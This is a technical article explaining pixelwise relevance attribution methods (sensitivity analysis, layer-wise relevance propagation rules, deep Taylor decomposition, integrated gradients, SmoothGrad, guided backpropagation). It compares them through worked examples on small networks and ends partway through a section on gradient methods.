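# Pixelwise Relevance Attribution and Interventional Explanations of Neural Networks

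## What a map of pixel scores claims

Pixelwise relevance attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. Given an image and an output, such as the score for the class "boat", a method assigns a number to every pixel, and these numbers form an attribution map. For a language model, these methods score tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software splits a text before the model processes it. Interventional explanations come from experiments in which a researcher changes part of the input or a unit inside the network, runs the network again and records the effect on the output. The two kinds of explanation can disagree about the same network and image without either being wrong, because they may measure different things.

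### Networks, outputs and heatmaps

A neural network is a sequence of layers, and each layer is a row of simple units. A unit multiplies every number that reaches it from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The most common such function in image classifiers is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. A unit k with inputs aⱼ, weights wⱼₖ and bias bₖ therefore has the output

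aₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ).

Training fixes the weights and biases. The attribution methods at issue here come afterwards and take the finished network as given.

The forward pass is the layer-by-layer computation from the pixels to the output. In a classifier, it ends with one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains the logit rather than the probability. This choice is sensible because the probability of "boat" also drops when the evidence for "car" goes up, so a map of the probability would mix the evidence for both classes.

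Backpropagation, the standard backward pass, runs from the output f to the pixels and computes the gradient, which has one entry per pixel. The entry ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes with pixel xᵢ while the other pixels stay fixed. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the best-known of the methods that pass scores backward, also runs from the output to the pixels, but it has its own rules for what each unit passes to the units below it.

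People usually view the resulting map as a heatmap, an image the same size as the input with positive scores in red and negative ones in blue. In an example from Montavon and colleagues, the red falls on the boats in a photograph and most of the background stays blank. For text, the heatmap is a sentence with some words coloured in. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents such maps for a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. "How many" received high scores for a numeric answer, as one would hope. But the name "charles" pushed the network towards a yes/no answer, which looks like an accident of the training data.

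### Dividing the output and measuring its slope

Readers of a heatmap can easily confuse three questions: how the network's output divides among the pixels, how the output would change if a pixel changed, and which pixels carry information about the true label. The answers can differ even in a model with no hidden layer.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses the linear classifier f(x) = Σₚ wₚxₚ to contrast decomposition with sensitivity analysis. A decomposition splits the output into terms that add up to it. This classifier's output is already a sum over pixels, so pixel p receives its weight times its value, wₚxₚ. Sensitivity analysis scores a pixel by how much a small change in it changes the output, commonly using the square of the slope, which here is wₚ².

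Suppose three pixels have weights 3, −2 and 5 and values 2, 1 and 0. The output is 6 − 2 + 0 = 4. The decomposition is (6, −2, 0), while the sensitivities are (9, 4, 25). The third pixel is black and adds nothing to the output, but it has the highest sensitivity because brightening it would change the output more than brightening either of the other two by the same amount. Squaring also hides that the second pixel counts against the class.

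The two sets of scores also add up to different quantities. The decomposition sums to 4, the value of the function, while the squared slopes sum to 38, the squared length of the gradient. As Montavon and colleagues point out, sensitivity analysis therefore explains the function's local steepness but not its value. This matters when pooling scores over a region. Samek and colleagues describe how researchers used LRP to compare the total relevance outside and inside an object's bounding box for the 20 categories of a standard image collection. Context mattered little for aeroplanes and sheep, but a good deal for chairs and sofas. Squared slopes could not show how much of the output comes from the context.

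On real photographs the contrast is easy to see. For a picture of a scooter, Samek and colleagues report large sensitivities on the empty street, where there is no scooter, whereas LRP put its scores on scooter-like structures. Their explanation is that painting motorbike-like shapes onto the street would certainly raise the score. They count the result in favour of LRP, and for a reader who wants to know what in the picture supports "scooter" it is. For a reader who wants to know where a change would matter, the street is not an absurd answer. (Strictly, a gradient covers only tiny changes, and a painted motorbike is a large one, so even this reading stretches what the sensitivity scores measure.)

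Part of the confusion probably comes from linear models. Setting pixel p to zero and leaving the rest alone lowers a linear model's output by exactly wₚxₚ, which is also the pixel's share of the output, so nobody has to say which of the two they mean. When there are nonlinear units between the pixels and the output, the two can differ.

### Information about the true label

Neither kind of score settles which pixels carry information about the label. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, show this with two inputs. The first contains the label y plus a disturbance ε, and the second contains the disturbance alone:

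x₁ = y + ε,  x₂ = ε.

Suppose one pixel shows an object with glare from a lamp over it, and the pixel next to it shows only the glare. The best linear model subtracts the second pixel from the first, f = x₁ − x₂ = y, with weights 1 and −1. For a label y = 1 and glare ε = 3, the pixel values are 4 and 3, the decomposition by weight times value is (4, −3), and both sensitivities are 1. The glare pixel scores high on both measures, even though it carries no information about the label on its own.

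Statisticians call a feature a suppressor variable if it is unrelated to the label by itself but a model can use it to cancel noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model will use age to correct the reading. They suggest that lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs.

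Kindermans and colleagues would give the glare pixel a score of 0. They would multiply the weights only by the part of the input that varies with the label, here (1, 0), which gives the scores (1, 0). These add up to the output of 1, just as (4, −3) does, so summing to the output is not enough to single out one map. The scores (4, −3) correctly describe the arithmetic that the model performs on this input, while (1, 0) describes where the label shows up in the data. The weights alone are not enough to work out where the label shows up, because the same weights would fit other data in which both pixels were informative.

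The example also shows that asking what would happen if a pixel changed is ambiguous. Overwriting the glare pixel with 0 in the image file raises the output from 1 to 4, but switching off the lamp and retaking the picture lowers both pixels by 3 and leaves the output at 1. Haufe and colleagues likewise observe that, in a nearly identical model, intervening on the suppressor itself and letting the other feature change as a result would not change the output.

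*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, warns that most of these methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution. It adds that their scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even more rarely. That seems right for changes in the photographed scene. The effect of an edit to the image file is easier to determine, because the network is available and anyone can run it on the edited image. But that result doesn't show how the network would respond if the lamp in the scene were changed, and readers can confuse the two.

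Haufe and colleagues note that a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex may be using it to predict performance, or may be subtracting its influence from some other feature. A regulator would care which, but a score for the attribute does not show this. They also argue that no current method can serve a regulator, a physician and a developer at once, because the three need different facts about the model and its data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) repeats an argument that people who learn that a feature is "important" often implicitly assume that it is statistically related to the label. This claim would need testing on readers, but it fits the common use of heatmaps to check a diagnosis.

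A map can also track something unrelated to the three questions. *Feature salience* (2026) reports controlled experiments on image classifiers in which the scores mostly followed high intensity and local contrast, whether or not the manipulated feature was informative. If this holds beyond the data, models and methods in the study, some heatmaps reflect the image more than the network.

### From sensitivity maps to causal questions

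Sensitivity analysis is the oldest of these approaches. Researchers had applied it in medical diagnosis, ecological modelling and the prediction of mutagenicity before Simonyan and colleagues used gradients in 2013 to draw "saliency maps" for image classifiers. Around the same time, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and observed the activations in later layers, which was a small intervention. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted to find which pixels contribute to a positive or negative classification, and how much, so that a human expert could check the decision. They rejected the gradient at the input because it has no direct relationship to the function's value there. They wanted contributions relative to the state of greatest uncertainty, where the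 classifier's output is zero. In 2017, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, and Sundararajan and colleagues measured contributions from a reference input that the user chooses.

More recent work increasingly uses causal language. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have received a different answer, such as the salary at which a bank's model would have approved a loan. For language models, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting every claim by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactual. Its running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Finding that some activations predict refusal is an association. Replacing those activations and seeing refusals become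 more frequent is an intervention. Stating what would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered is a counterfactual. Evidence at a lower level does not support a claim at a higher one, and the paper argues that interpretations in the field often make such unsupported claims.

### A function of two pixels

A function of two pixels is small enough to work through by hand and already departs from the linear case:

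f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

The output equals the total brightness of the two pixels, capped at 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the total is 2 and f = 1. Shrikumar and colleagues criticised earlier attribution methods using a network that saturates in this way, at this same input.

Here are two networks that compute the function:

A(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

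B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Network A has one hidden unit, with weights −1 and −1 and a bias of 1. Its output unit subtracts the hidden unit's activation from a bias of 1. Network B has two hidden units. Each has weights 1 and 1, and their biases are 0 and −1. The output unit subtracts the second hidden unit's activation from the first's.

A and B give equal outputs on every input that the definition allows. Let s = x₁ + x₂. If s lies between 0 and 1, A gives 1 − (1 − s) = s and B gives s − 0 = s. At (0.25, 0.5), for example, both return 0.75. If s is 1 or more, A gives 1 − 0 = 1 and B gives s − (s − 1) = 1. The restriction to non-negative pixels is needed because at s = −1 network A would return −1 and network B would return 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call networks with equal outputs on all inputs functionally equivalent.

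A and B compute their output at (1, 1) very differently. A's single hidden unit receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and has an activation of zero, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the output unit's bias. In B, both hidden units are active, at 2 and 1, and the output is their difference. No one can tell the two networks apart just by feeding in pixels and reading the outputs. A backward pass, however, goes through different units with different activations in each network, and researchers disagree about whether the two pixels' scores should be allowed to differ between the networks for that reason.

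## Relevance: how an output is divided among pixels layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation can give the equivalent networks A and B different maps. It divides the value of the output among the units one layer down, then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. The share that arrives at a unit or a pixel is its relevance. The original definition did not specify how to divide the value, and much of the later disagreement is about that choice.

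### What conservation requires

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, which many different algorithms can satisfy. Write Rₖ for the relevance of unit k, and let k send a message mⱼₖ down to every unit j that feeds into it. The messages have to meet three conditions:

1. The relevance of the output unit is the output itself, f(x).
2. The messages that a unit sends add up to its own relevance: Σⱼ mⱼₖ = Rₖ.
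3. The relevance of any lower unit is the sum of the messages it receives: Rⱼ = Σₖ mⱼₖ.

Summing the last condition over a layer gives Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σⱼ Σₖ mⱼₖ, which by the condition before it equals Σₖ Rₖ, the total for the layer above. The total is therefore the same in every layer, a property called conservation, and the pixel scores sum to f(x).

The requirement that the scores sum to the output is weak, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample. They give each pixel in a linear classifier a share of the output in proportion to the absolute value of its term. For the three-pixel classifier from the previous section (weights 3, −2 and 5, pixel values 2, 1 and 0), the absolute values are 6, 2 and 0, so the scores are (3, 1, 0). These sum to the output of 4, but the second pixel has a positive score although it lowered the output. Under this scheme every score has the same sign as the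 output, and a map could never show evidence against the class.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give two cruder cases that also conserve relevance. One spreads the output evenly over the pixels, here (1.33, 1.33, 1.33). The other assigns all of it to the first pixel regardless of the image, here (4, 0, 0). In their view, nobody can list every property a meaningful map should have, so the rest has to come from the choice of algorithm.

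### Rules for a single unit

The usual formulas start from how much each input contributed during the forward pass. Input j contributes zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ to unit k, and the contributions and the bias add up to zₖ = Σⱼ zⱼₖ + bₖ. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in the same proportions:

mⱼₖ = (zⱼₖ / zₖ) Rₖ.

This gives the familiar decomposition (6, −2, 0) for the three-pixel classifier. An input whose contribution has the opposite sign to the unit's total receives relevance opposite in sign to the unit's own.

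LRP-0 conserves relevance exactly only when there is no bias. Otherwise the messages add up to Rₖ(1 − bₖ/zₖ), and the bias absorbs the remainder. For example, a unit with contributions of 3 and 1, a bias of 4 and a relevance of 8 passes on only 4. If the bias is negative, the unit passes on more than it received. Bach and colleagues allow the remainder to be shared among the inputs instead, but a bias does not belong to any particular input, so any way of sharing it is a convention.

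The rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9 to a unit with a relevance of 1. The total is 0.1, so the messages are 100 and −99. LRP-ε moves the denominator away from zero by a constant ε. With ε = 0.4, chosen large to keep the arithmetic simple, the messages shrink to 20 and −19.8. These sum to 0.2, so the stabiliser has absorbed 0.8 of the relevance. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider some of this loss useful, because units with weak or contradictory inputs then pass on little relevance and the map becomes less noisy.

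Another group of rules treats positive and negative contributions differently. LRP-αβ divides αRₖ among the positive contributions and −βRₖ among the negative ones, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays at Rₖ. LRP-γ multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. The z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions. For non-negative activations, it is the same as LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, and LRP-γ approaches it as γ grows.

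Pixels need separate treatment because, unlike ReLU activations, they can be negative after preprocessing. The w² rule distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. The zᴮ rule accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values, l and h. The table shows each rule applied to the three-pixel classifier, treated as a single unit with a relevance of 4 and no bias. Superscript plus and minus denote the positive and negative parts of a number, and "total" is the sum of the numerator over all inputs.

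| Rule | Share of Rₖ that goes to input j | Scores for the three pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | zⱼₖ / zₖ | (6, −2, 0) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε) for positive zₖ | (4.8, −1.6, 0) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / total | (4.8, −0.8, 0) |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | α zⱼₖ⁺ / total − β zⱼₖ⁻ / total | (8, −4, 0) |
| z⁺ | zⱼₖ⁺ / total | (4, 0, 0) |
| w² | wⱼₖ² / total | (0.95, 0.42, 2.63) |
| zᴮ, pixels from 0 to 2 | (zⱼₖ − lⱼwⱼₖ⁺ − hⱼwⱼₖ⁻) / total | (3, 1, 0) |
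| Flat | 1 / number of inputs | (1.33, 1.33, 1.33) |

The w² rule gives most of the relevance to the black pixel, much as sensitivity analysis did. The zᴮ rule gives the second pixel a score of 1, even though that pixel lowered the output by 2. The pixel could have been as bright as 2, which would have lowered the output by 4, and the rule counts the difference as a positive contribution.

Three rows have the same scores as the three schemes used as bad examples. The flat rule is identical to the even split, and practitioners use it only to make a map coarser. The matches for z⁺ and zᴮ are coincidences of this image and pixel range. Still, nobody could tell from this map alone whether a well-reasoned rule or an absurd one had produced it, so a rule needs some other justification.

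### LRP-0 and the gradient

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 assigns each pixel a relevance equal to its value times the gradient, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trace this observation to an early paper by Shrikumar and co-authors. The proof works one layer at a time, from the output back to the pixels.

At the output, relevance is f, and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds there. Now assume that it holds for a layer, so that Rₖ = aₖgₖ, where gₖ = ∂f/∂aₖ. If unit k is active, its activation aₖ equals zₖ, and the two cancel in the message:

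mⱼₖ = (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · zₖgₖ = aⱼwⱼₖgₖ.

An inactive unit has zero relevance and sends no messages. Adding up the messages gives Rⱼ = aⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖgₖ, where the sum runs over active units k. By the chain rule, this sum is ∂f/∂aⱼ, because a ReLU has slope 1 when active and slope 0 when inactive. So the claim holds one layer further down and, by repeating the argument, at the pixels.

Bach and colleagues stress that LRP differs from methods that use derivatives and works even where a unit has no derivative. This is true of LRP's general definition. A hyperbolic tangent unit, for example, flattens out near 1, so an input total of 3 produces an activation of 0.995 but a slope of only about 0.01. Gradient times input attributes only 0.03 to the inputs, while LRP-0 distributes the full 0.995. With ReLUs, however, the two methods give the same result, so LRP-0 has the gradient's faults. Samek and colleagues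 report that LRP-0 maps become noisy in deep networks, where gradients vary erratically from one input to the next, and they would use the rule only for simple functions, such as a network's very top layers.

### Scores for the two-pixel function

The function f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) is flat around the input (1, 1), so its gradient there is zero and LRP-0 must give both pixels a score of 0. In both networks, LRP-0 assigns the output of 1 to a bias instead.

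In network A the hidden unit is inactive, so the output unit's bias receives all the relevance. In network B the hidden units contribute 2 and −1 to the output, so their relevances are 2 and −1. The first hidden unit has no bias and sends a relevance of 1 to each pixel. The second has an input of 1 from each pixel and a bias of −1, for a total of 1. It therefore sends −1 to each pixel and assigns (−1/1) · (−1) = 1 to its bias. The two messages to each pixel cancel, so the pixel relevances are (0, 0).

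The z⁺ rule gives a different result because it leaves out the second hidden unit in network B, whose contribution is negative. All the relevance goes to the first hidden unit and then equally to the pixels, giving (0.5, 0.5). In network A the only positive contribution to the output is the bias. Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance, so the pixels again receive (0, 0). LRP-γ lies between these results. With γ = 1, the pixels of network B receive 4/9 each and a bias receives 1/9, while the pixels of network A receive nothing for any γ.

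So z⁺ and LRP-γ lack implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores. Someone who saw (0, 0) for one network and (0.5, 0.5) for the other would probably conclude, wrongly, that only the second used the pixels, because the maps don't show that the difference lies in the networks' wiring. This problem remains even if one argues that a method describing how networks work should give different scores to networks that work differently.

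Neither result is clearly better. Scores of zero seem odd because the two pixels are the network's only input. Scores of 0.5 seem natural, but any rule that treats the pixels alike and assigns no relevance to the biases would have to produce them. They also don't predict the effect of an edit, since blackening one pixel leaves the output at 1.

### Different rules at different depths

In practice, users of LRP combine several rules in one backward pass, called a composite. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-ε for the fully connected layers near the output, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer below. For convolutional layers, whose units each receive input from a small patch of the layer below, they recommend LRP-γ or LRP-αβ. They reason that a deep stack of such layers is so nonlinear that no one can reliably separate the positive from the negative effect of each pixel.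 These two rules favour positive contributions, which assigns relevance to groups of pixels instead. The zᴮ rule applies to the first layer. In their example, a composite of LRP-ε and z⁺ assigns most of the relevance for the class "rooster" to the bird's head and comb.

Other kinds of layer have simpler conventions. Max-pooling passes on only the largest of several activations, so all the relevance goes to that one. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply. Batch normalisation rescales activations by fixed amounts after training, so users merge it into the neighbouring layer before running LRP.

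Montavon and colleagues originally used z⁺ in every layer except the first. This had a serious drawback. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found in *When Explanations Lie* that the resulting maps hardly depend on the network's later layers. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that a composite with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers restores a dependence on the class, but they add that this works only because convolutional layers mix little information between distant parts of an image. The z⁺ pattern below the fully connected layers stays fixed, and the upper layers can only strengthen or weaken parts of it, for instance in the cells of an 8-by-8 grid.

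The choice of composite is partly subjective. In a 2019 overview of LRP, quoted by Sixt and Landgraf, Montavon et al. advise users to inspect the network's layers and to ask the human which kind of explanation is most understandable. This is sensible advice for presenting a result, but a map that is easy to read may still misrepresent the network. A user who tries several composites and keeps the clearest map cannot count its clarity as evidence that it is accurate.

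### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues offered deep Taylor decomposition as the missing justification for choices that had until then been mainly heuristic. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point x̃ by a linear one:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σₚ (xₚ − x̃ₚ) · ∂f/∂xₚ, with the derivatives taken at x̃.

If x̃ is a root point, where f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum can serve as pixel scores. A good root point for a photograph of a building would be nearly the same photograph with the building blurred out. The scores then describe what distinguishes the photograph from one without the building.

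Applying this to a whole network rarely works. Finding a root point is slow and may fail, and the nearest one can look identical to the original image, since tiny perturbations can change a network's output. The function may also be far from linear between the root point and the image. For the two-pixel function, the only root point is (0, 0), where the slope in each pixel is 1 as soon as either brightens. The expansion therefore gives the scores (1, 1), which sum to 2, although the output is 1.

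Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each unit's relevance separately, in terms of the activations one layer down. In its usual form the argument has four premises:

1. The relevance of unit k is its activation times a positive constant, Rₖ = aₖcₖ.
2. There is a root point ã for this unit, a set of lower-layer activations at which Rₖ is zero and which that layer could really produce.
3. The unit is linear between ã and the actual activations, so that the expansion has no remainder and its terms sum to Rₖ.
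4. The relevances Rⱼ in the lower layer again have the form of an activation times a constant, so the same step works there.

Granted these premises, each propagation rule corresponds to a direction in which to look for the root point. Start at the actual activations a and move along a line a − tv until the unit's total reaches zero. That happens at t = zₖ / Σⱼ wⱼₖvⱼ, and the terms of the expansion are then

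mⱼₖ = (wⱼₖvⱼ / Σᵢ wᵢₖvᵢ) Rₖ.

The w² rule comes from setting v equal to the weights, which leads to the nearest root point. The z⁺ rule comes from moving only the inputs with positive weights, each in proportion to its activation. The zᴮ rule comes from moving every pixel towards the end of its permitted range that lowers the unit's total.

For the three-pixel classifier's image, (2, 1, 0), the nearest root point is about (1.68, 1.21, −0.53), which is not a possible image if pixels cannot be negative. The z⁺ rule compares the image with (0.67, 1, 0), in which only the first pixel is darker. The zᴮ rule compares it with (1, 1.5, 0), in which the first pixel is darker and the second brighter. All three points give an output of zero, but the scores in the table differ because each set is based on a different point. A heatmap does not normally show which point was used.

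LRP-0 and LRP-ε fit into the same scheme. Samek and colleagues derive LRP-0 from a root point that approaches the origin, where all activations are zero. They explain that its maps are noisy because this point is far from the data. LRP-ε corresponds to a point somewhat closer to the actual activations. LRP-αβ has such a derivation only in the z⁺ case.

The assumption that cₖ is constant needs the most justification. It holds at the output, where cₖ is 1. In lower layers, cₖ depends on the weights and relevances above, and these relevances change with the input. Samek and colleagues argue that treating cₖ as constant is still a fair approximation, because the dependence passes through two nested sums over many units, which dilute the influence of any single activation. Montavon and colleagues also require biases of zero or less, to guarantee that a root exists at the origin. Trained networks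 seldom meet this condition, so Montavon and colleagues treat positive biases as additional neurons.

Deep Taylor decomposition was tested on a network trained to output 100 if an image contained a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 and 0 otherwise. A distractor digit from 4 to 9 appeared beside the target digit. In a network with one layer of nonlinear units, the w² and zᴮ rules conserved relevance and produced no negative scores, as proved. Taylor expansion of the whole function at the nearest root point lost much of the relevance. With a second nonlinear layer, deep Taylor maps were still complete, while expansion of the whole function gave noisy maps.

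These results confirm the algebra, but they provide less evidence about whether the maps are right. According to Montavon and colleagues, requiring that no score be negative amounts to assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence. That assumption is false for the three-pixel classifier.

### The critique of the root points

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its inputs fall into regions within which the gradient is constant. Sixt and Landgraf point out that a first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that applying the expansion layer by layer does not relax this condition. The root point for a unit must stay within the region where the rest of the network, from that layer up to the output, is linear. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so the neighbourhood of an input in which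 a root point is permitted may be tiny.

Network B violates the condition at (1, 1). The z⁺ rule passes the whole output to the first hidden unit, whose activation is x₁ + x₂. The unit's relevance is 1 and its activation is 2, so c = 1/2. The rule's root point for this unit is (0, 0). On the way to that point, the total brightness falls below 1 and the second hidden unit switches off. The first unit's relevance then equals its activation, so c = 1. The score of (0.5, 0.5) depends on treating c as constant, although it doubles between the input and the root point.

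Non-positive biases do not solve the problem either. Sixt and Landgraf give the example of a layer with a bias of −1 on each unit. The output and the gradient are both zero at the origin. Any input with a positive output has a non-zero gradient, so it lies in another region.

Their next result concerns root points that satisfy the condition. If each layer's root point stays fixed while the input varies within its region, the recursion reduces, up to a constant term, to ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃), the gradient at the input multiplied pixel by pixel by the difference between the input and the root point. With x̃ = 0, this is again gradient times input. Deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to be more stable than the gradient, but in this case its result still depends directly on the gradient.

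The remaining possibility is that root points move with the input. Suppose a unit has relevance Rⱼ = w(aⱼ − ãⱼ), where the root point ãⱼ depends on aⱼ. The expansion one layer down uses the slope of this expression, w(1 − ∂ãⱼ/∂aⱼ). The theory restricts where the root point may lie but hardly restricts how fast it moves as the input changes, so one can choose a rate that produces any slope, and with it any scores in the layer below. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify virtually any explanation.

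This is a strong objection to the theory but a weaker one to the rules. Applying z⁺ still gives one definite map, because the practical version treats cₖ as a constant and never computes those slopes. But the rule can no longer be said to follow from the Taylor theorem. Its maps might still be useful or accurate, but it would take tests to establish that.

Sixt and Landgraf also measured how often the practical rules leave the region. They built a network of three ReLU layers with ten units each, random weights and non-positive biases, and drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1. For each root point, they checked whether the gradient equalled the gradient at the input, as it always would if the premises held. No rule reached 100%, and LRP-γ with γ = 1 reached only 38.7%. In 13.85% of cases, the root point had the same output as the input, so comparing the two could not explain the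 output.

Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so the true share is the same or lower. The experiment used a tiny, untrained network, which is enough to refute a general claim but does not show how often root points fall outside the input's region in a real classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to get worse with depth, since deeper networks have more regions. Their argument is plausible, but the experiment did not vary depth.

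Root points can fall outside the region where the network is linear. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) addresses this problem by optimising their selection. The method keeps the Taylor framework but does not assume that a simple propagation rule finds suitable root points by itself.

### Attention, normalisation and gates

All the rules so far are for units that multiply their inputs by fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply activations by one another. For each token, an attention layer takes a weighted average of information from other tokens. The network computes the weights afresh for every text by scoring how well the tokens match and turning the scores into weights with the softmax function. Transformers also contain gates, which multiply one signal by another, and normalisation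 layers, which divide a token's vector of activations by a measure of its size.

Layers that multiply two computed values need new rules because gradient times input doesn't conserve relevance there. Let y = uv, with u = 2 and v = 3. Gradient times input gives each factor the full product, 6, so the scores sum to 12, twice the output. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each factor half. Earlier versions of LRP for recurrent networks gave all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Both rules conserve relevance, but the older one treats the gate as a fixed weight, while AttnLRP also traces where the gate's value came from. In attention, AttnLRP therefore sends relevance back both to the information a token gathered and to the query-key match that determined how much it gathered.

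For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a Taylor expansion at the current input. If xᵢ is a matching score, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, the score receives a relevance of xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ). For example, two scores of 1 give two weights of 0.5. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has 0, the scores receive 0.5 and −0.5. These signs make sense because raising the first score would shift attention towards its token, while raising the second would shift it away. The two relevances sum to 0 rather than 1 because the constant term of the expansion absorbs the rest, much as a bias does.

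Normalisation poses the opposite problem to products. If a layer only divides a vector by its size, doubling every entry leaves the output unchanged. Gradient times input therefore sums to exactly zero across the layer, and all the relevance disappears. AttnLRP treats the size as a constant, so each entry passes its relevance straight down. This restores conservation by leaving unexplained how each entry affected the common scale.

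At the network's input, each token is a vector of numbers. Adding up the relevance of these numbers gives one score per token, as Montavon and colleagues do with the three colour channels of a pixel. Users can also stop the backward pass earlier to read the relevance of internal units. Relevance patching uses LRP's coefficients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation.

Each new architecture used to require new LRP rules for its layers. DynamicLRP (2025) attaches rules to the elementary operations that make up a network's computation, such as additions and multiplications, which makes LRP easier to run on a new language model. Users must still choose whether a gate receives half of the relevance or none, and different choices will produce different maps from the same model and text.

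## Contribution relative to a baseline: gradients and path methods

The root points behind the LRP rules vary from unit to unit, and users of LRP rarely look at them. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT instead compare the whole image with one reference image, the baseline, which the user chooses. The baseline represents the absence of the image's features, and for photographs it is usually a black image. Researchers introduced it to address the failures of earlier gradient methods, which had no explicit baseline.

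### Gradients and their noise

The simplest map gives pixel i the score ∂f/∂xᵢ, which can be computed in a single backward pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used such maps to initialize a segmentation algorithm, which could then outline objects without a network trained for segmentation. For the two-pixel function f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), however, the map is zero at (1, 1) because the function is flat there.

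Gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in ReLU networks, is also zero there, and elsewhere it can change abruptly. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a ReLU unit with one input and a bias of −10. As the input rises past 10, its score jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10 and the bias's score drops to −10, although the output barely changes. In their experiments on simulated DNA, such jumps gave weak matches to a protein-binding pattern unduly high scores.

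SmoothGrad is meant to reduce the noise that erratic gradients cause in maps of deep networks. It averages the gradient over N copies of the image with random noise added:

scoreᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x + εₙ,

where each εₙ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports more coherent maps, also when the averaging is applied to integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, but coherence is a judgement about appearance. *AdaptGrad* (2024) objects that some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range and that these add noise of their own, a proportion of up to 12.6% in almost every map. Networks A and B show what can go wrong. With σ = 1, a deliberately large value, SmoothGrad gives each pixel 0.24 in network A and 0.16 in network B. The difference comes from copies with negative total brightness, on which the two networks disagree.

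In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) still describe gradient and integrated-gradients maps as often noisy and unstable, and try to fix this by changing the network instead of the attribution method. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to cause as much error as possible. This concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels, raising an index of concentration from 0.49 to 0.68. However, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.9% to 80.5%, and the maps became somewhat less stable relative to changes in the output. The cleaner maps also do not explain the network that was in use before retraining.

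### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation aims to isolate the patterns that excite units in higher layers by altering the backward pass at each ReLU. The ordinary backward pass blocks the signal if the unit was inactive in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative signals. If g is the signal arriving at a unit with total z, the unit passes down g when z > 0 and g > 0, and 0 otherwise.

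This means that the method can miss evidence against the class. Sundararajan and colleagues give the network

C(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

With x₁ = 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0, but guided backpropagation always gives x₂ a score of 0. For the two-pixel function at (1, 1), guided backpropagation gives scores of (0, 0) in network A and (1, 1) in network B. In B, it blocks the negative signal through the second hidden unit, which would otherwise cancel the positive signal through the first.

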